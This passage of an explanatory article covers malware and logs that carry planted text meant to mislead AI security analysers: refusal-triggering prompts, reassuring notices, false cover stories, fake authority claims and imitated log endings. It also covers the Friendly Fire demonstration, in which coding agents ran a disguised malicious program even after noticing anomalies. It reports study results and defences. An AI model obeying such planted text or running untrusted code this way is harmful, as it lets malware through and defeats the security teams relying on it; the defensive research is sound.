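According to the analysis quoted on Schneier on Security, such a comment could confuse a poorly built system that relies mainly on a language model. No named product is known to have passed a Hades package as safe because of the comment.

In a separate incident, a malicious package in npm, the equivalent collection for JavaScript, repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times. The attacker probably hoped to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, before the model reached the harmful code.

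On 31 August 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (Markovic, 2026) reported the first of these cases linked to a Russia-aligned group. ESET had found a script that the group, UAC-0099, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and described it in more detail on 10 September.

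ESET thinks the comment shows that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This is plausible, because in other recent attacks the group's malware checked whether common analysis programs were running. But BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports do not identify any model or product that GuardBreaker got past. A successful attack might leave little trace, since the only sign would be an unfinished analysis.

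### How often planted text works

Talos looked for planted text in malware and tested how well it works. Its study, published in October 2026, covers 84 samples from four malware families (FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE), collected between January 2025 and July 2026. *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), published in the group's newsletter, describes techniques ranging from simple comments to "template spraying", a more advanced method designed to trick particular language models. The planted text supplements other methods of evasion. MANTLEMAZE, for example, also exploits flawed drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware, to switch off security software.

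The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Cadieux applies this figure to the techniques in general, but Fetterman gives it only for the best ones. The figure doesn't measure how often such malware gets past real products, which may check a file in several other ways.

A 35% success rate is still attractive to an attacker who only has to add one comment. But the text has to be readable for a model to act on it, and Fetterman concludes that defenders can always detect it. Talos found many samples by searching for such language, so the 84 samples can't show how common the technique is among malware as a whole.

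In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare, a company that runs websites' code on its own network, found scripts containing thousands of lines of reassuring notices to AI reviewers, in several languages. The scripts' users were trying to run proxy services, which relay other people's traffic. In a larger experiment, published in Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), the researchers scattered similar notices through 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive and made 18,400 requests to seven models.

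The results differed greatly between models. With 20 notices in each script, one inexpensive model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. Another's rose from 65% to 75%, and reached 91% with 1,000 notices. Averaged over the seven models, 20 notices barely changed the detection rate, from 68% to 67%, but 1,000 made the scripts look more suspicious and raised it to 75%.

Cloudflare nevertheless describes a "bypass zone" in which notices make up less than 1% of a file. Detection there was 53%, compared with 67% for unaltered scripts. Most of that gap probably comes from file size. Twenty short notices are a tiny part of a large file but a substantial part of a small one, and the models missed most large files anyway:

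| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected with no notices | Detected with 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94% | 99% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 71% | 64% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70% | 73% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 18% | 12% |

The largest scripts contained a few malicious lines among thousands of lines of ordinary library code. Some of these files exceeded the models' context windows, but the models also missed malicious code that fit. Hiding malicious code in harmless material therefore worked much better than claiming it was safe.

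Very large numbers of notices also caused some of the most capable models to return garbled text or refuse to answer, so the system received no usable verdict. An automatic filter that blocks a script only after a clear "malicious" verdict would let the script through in these cases.

### A cover story instead of an order

Much of the text in these cases is easy to recognise because it contains instructions to the model or outrageous requests. Choi and colleagues tested a subtler approach, adding a false cover story to malware without giving the model any instructions. The story presented the malware as part of a real company's security software. Genuine security software also monitors files and other programs, so this provided an innocent explanation for functions that would otherwise look suspicious.

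The researchers tested the cover story on 50 malicious Windows programs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of them malicious without the story, but labelled 30 of those 35 harmless when it was added. When the researchers instead added an instruction to change the verdict, the model labelled none of the 35 harmless. The cover story also changed 16 of 40 verdicts on Linux programs.

The results depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were harder to mislead, but they often rated the altered files as less serious or became less confident. Those changes could still help an attacker if a busy team investigates the most serious cases first.

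Each file went to the model only once, so the attacker could not try several stories on it. However, Choi and colleagues had already changed their general approach after some models recognised an earlier version as an attempt to excuse the file. The models also saw only evidence extracted from the files, whereas an analyst who ran the programs would have seen them behave as malware.

This experiment qualifies Fetterman's point about detection, because a search for instructions to an AI system would not have found the cover story, even though it was readable. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) reports that neural networks can find planted text in compiled programs, but do so less well when an attacker disguises that text from the tool that lists a program's text.

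### Hostile text in logs and email

An attacker can plant text in a log without sending anyone a file. A web server typically logs the address each visitor requests and the name of the visitor's browser, both of which the visitor's computer supplies. A single request can therefore carry both an attack on the server and text meant to hide the attack.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each version of the test, the researchers generated 200 entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and added planted text to those 120. They tried four kinds of text:

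- blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions
- false claims to speak for the security team
- imitations of the end of the log, followed by an official-looking verdict
- orders made to look like encoded data

The blunt orders never made the model classify an attack as harmless, and the imitation code failed at every task. These failures serve as a rough control, since they show that the model normally recognised the attacks. False claims of authority, however, made the model label 68% of attacks harmless when no defence was in place.

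The summaries were the weakest point. When the planted text imitated the end of the log, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or wrongly concluded that no action was needed. None of them explicitly labelled the attack "harmless", so a program that checked only for that label would not have detected these failures.

Pandey and Bhujang then tried three defences. They marked each part of the log as untrusted data and told the model not to treat it as instructions. In another version, they also removed suspicious phrases. In the last, they kept the marking but limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table shows the success rate of whichever text worked best in each case:

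| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked, with fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The paper emphasises the average attack success rate over all four kinds of text, which fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. That average includes the two kinds that rarely worked, which an attacker would soon abandon. Against the most successful text, removing suspicious phrases worked about as well as fixed answers did for summaries and recommendations, and better for classification, but at least a fifth of the attacks still succeeded at each task.

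These rates may not apply to newer models, and the artificial logs were tidier than real ones. For example, real systems often cut long entries short, which could remove the planted text or the evidence of the attack. The experiment is more useful for comparing tasks. When writing a summary, the model selects what to mention, so planted text has more ways to influence the output.

Models that check for phishing have the same weakness. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that text on a phishing website could make a model give the wrong verdict, refuse to answer or return output that the rest of the system couldn't use. The attacks worked in controlled tests and on real phishing sites.

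An operator's instructions can do as much harm as planted text. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, acting as an email assistant, let through less than 1% of phishing messages when its instructions put security first and 97% when they emphasised efficiency. The model did much better with instructions to look for specific signs, especially a link that didn't match the sender's address. But an attacker controls both, so a careful one can make them match.

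### Friendly Fire: when the reviewer runs the malware

A model that only gives a verdict can mislead an analyst, but an AI agent can also start programs because it has tools for running commands. In July 2026 researchers demonstrated an attack called Friendly Fire on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how the researchers added files to a copy of a free software library and asked each agent to test the library's security.

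The planted material included ordinary-looking documentation and a disguised malicious program. This material led the agents to conclude that running the program was part of the security review, so they ran it on the computer they were using. The user had only asked for a review of someone else's code.

Both agents were running in modes where an AI classifier approves commands it considers safe, so a person doesn't have to confirm each one. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program.

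As with the cover story, the subtlety of the text seems to have mattered. Another library's maintainer had earlier planted a blunt instruction for AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected and stopped it, although some other agents did not. When the Friendly Fire researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the altered library contained prompt injections, neither model found them.

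AI Now's researchers say they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that a default setup can fail badly but not how often it would. They also did not try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs.

The institute argues that developers can't fix the flaw within the models. It recommends that an agent not read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, or if people use its output for security decisions. The demonstration strongly supports the advice about running code, but much less so the condition about security decisions, which would rule out almost any AI analyst, including one that only advises a person.

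### Making a model treat text as evidence

Fetterman's main recommendation is to build analysis systems that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Operators usually try to do this by marking the untrusted material and explaining the marks to the model. In the log experiment, marking cut the success rate of false authority claims in classification from 68% to 15%, but the best attack on summaries still worked 75% of the time. The marks are also text that the model has to interpret, so they aren't a firm barrier.

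A model can also be misled by a false statement that it treats as evidence. Choi and colleagues instructed Gemini to verify claims before trusting them. This roughly halved the number of harmless verdicts, but Gemini still labelled 42.9% of the malicious files harmless. They therefore recommend separating facts the system has verified from claims the file's author could have invented.

An ordinary program can do some of this checking. If a file appears to come from a well-known company, the program can look for a valid digital signature, which an outsider can't forge without the company's secret key. The model would then receive the claim along with the result of the check. This wouldn't settle every case, since some legitimate software has no signature and criminals sometimes steal keys. As another safeguard, Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the parts of a log that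 support any verdict of "harmless".

### Refusals and searches for planted text

A refusal, like an empty or garbled answer, gives no verdict on the file, so a system should never treat it as a clean result. If every file that gets such a response goes to a person, GuardBreaker can delay the analysis but can't by itself get malware accepted.

Cisco Talos warned in August 2026 that refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation, and that the attacker may finish before a person can step in. An attacker could also deliberately create manual work for a security team by submitting harmless scripts containing text that makes the AI refuse to analyze them. If the team can examine 50 files a day by hand, 500 such scripts would occupy it for ten days. Running refused files through other detectors first would reduce the load.

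Talos wants security teams to control a model's safety filters so that they can relax them when examining malware. Looser filters should help against GuardBreaker, but not against a false cover story. Refusals can also occur without an attacker. Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses.

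Defenders can also search files for text addressed to AI systems, as both Fetterman and Cadieux advise. Such text is a useful warning sign, but many legitimate files now include instructions for AI coding tools. If a company had 100 files containing malicious text for AI systems and 5,000 containing legitimate instructions, a search that flagged them all would be right only about 2% of the time. A match is therefore better treated as one clue among several than as a reason to block a file.

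Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads a script. This would remove the text that FRUITSHELL, Hades and GuardBreaker use, but not text that an attacker stores in a program's data or in a log. It would also discard evidence, because including 1,000 notices in a script made Cloudflare's models more likely to detect it. An operator can keep that evidence by having a separate program record suspicious comments before deleting them.

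### Limiting what the model can do

The surest way to prevent an attack like Friendly Fire is to give the reviewing model no way to run code. The model might still misjudge a file, but it couldn't run it. This restriction also makes the model less useful, because running a program is often the best way to find out what it does.

If an agent needs to run code, the operator can confine it to a sandbox without passwords or access to important systems. AI Now warns that sandboxes have flaws too and cites two found in Claude Code's sandbox. The operator can also have a person approve each command, but people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them, much as analysts may stop trusting a detector that raises too many false alarms.

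Conventional detectors remain useful because most planted text has no effect on them. A comment about nuclear weapons doesn't change what a script does when it runs, and a signature for the malicious code will still match. The additions in Choi and colleagues' experiment did affect Windows Defender, because they altered the structure of the files. Defender missed 10 of the 39 Windows programs it had originally detected, so it kept about three-quarters of its detections, while Gemini kept at most five of its 35.

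An operator can preserve this advantage by letting the language model increase suspicion of a file but never cancel another detector's alarm. Planted text could then hide only malware that the other detectors had missed. But the model could no longer dismiss false alarms, which is one of the main reasons security teams want it.
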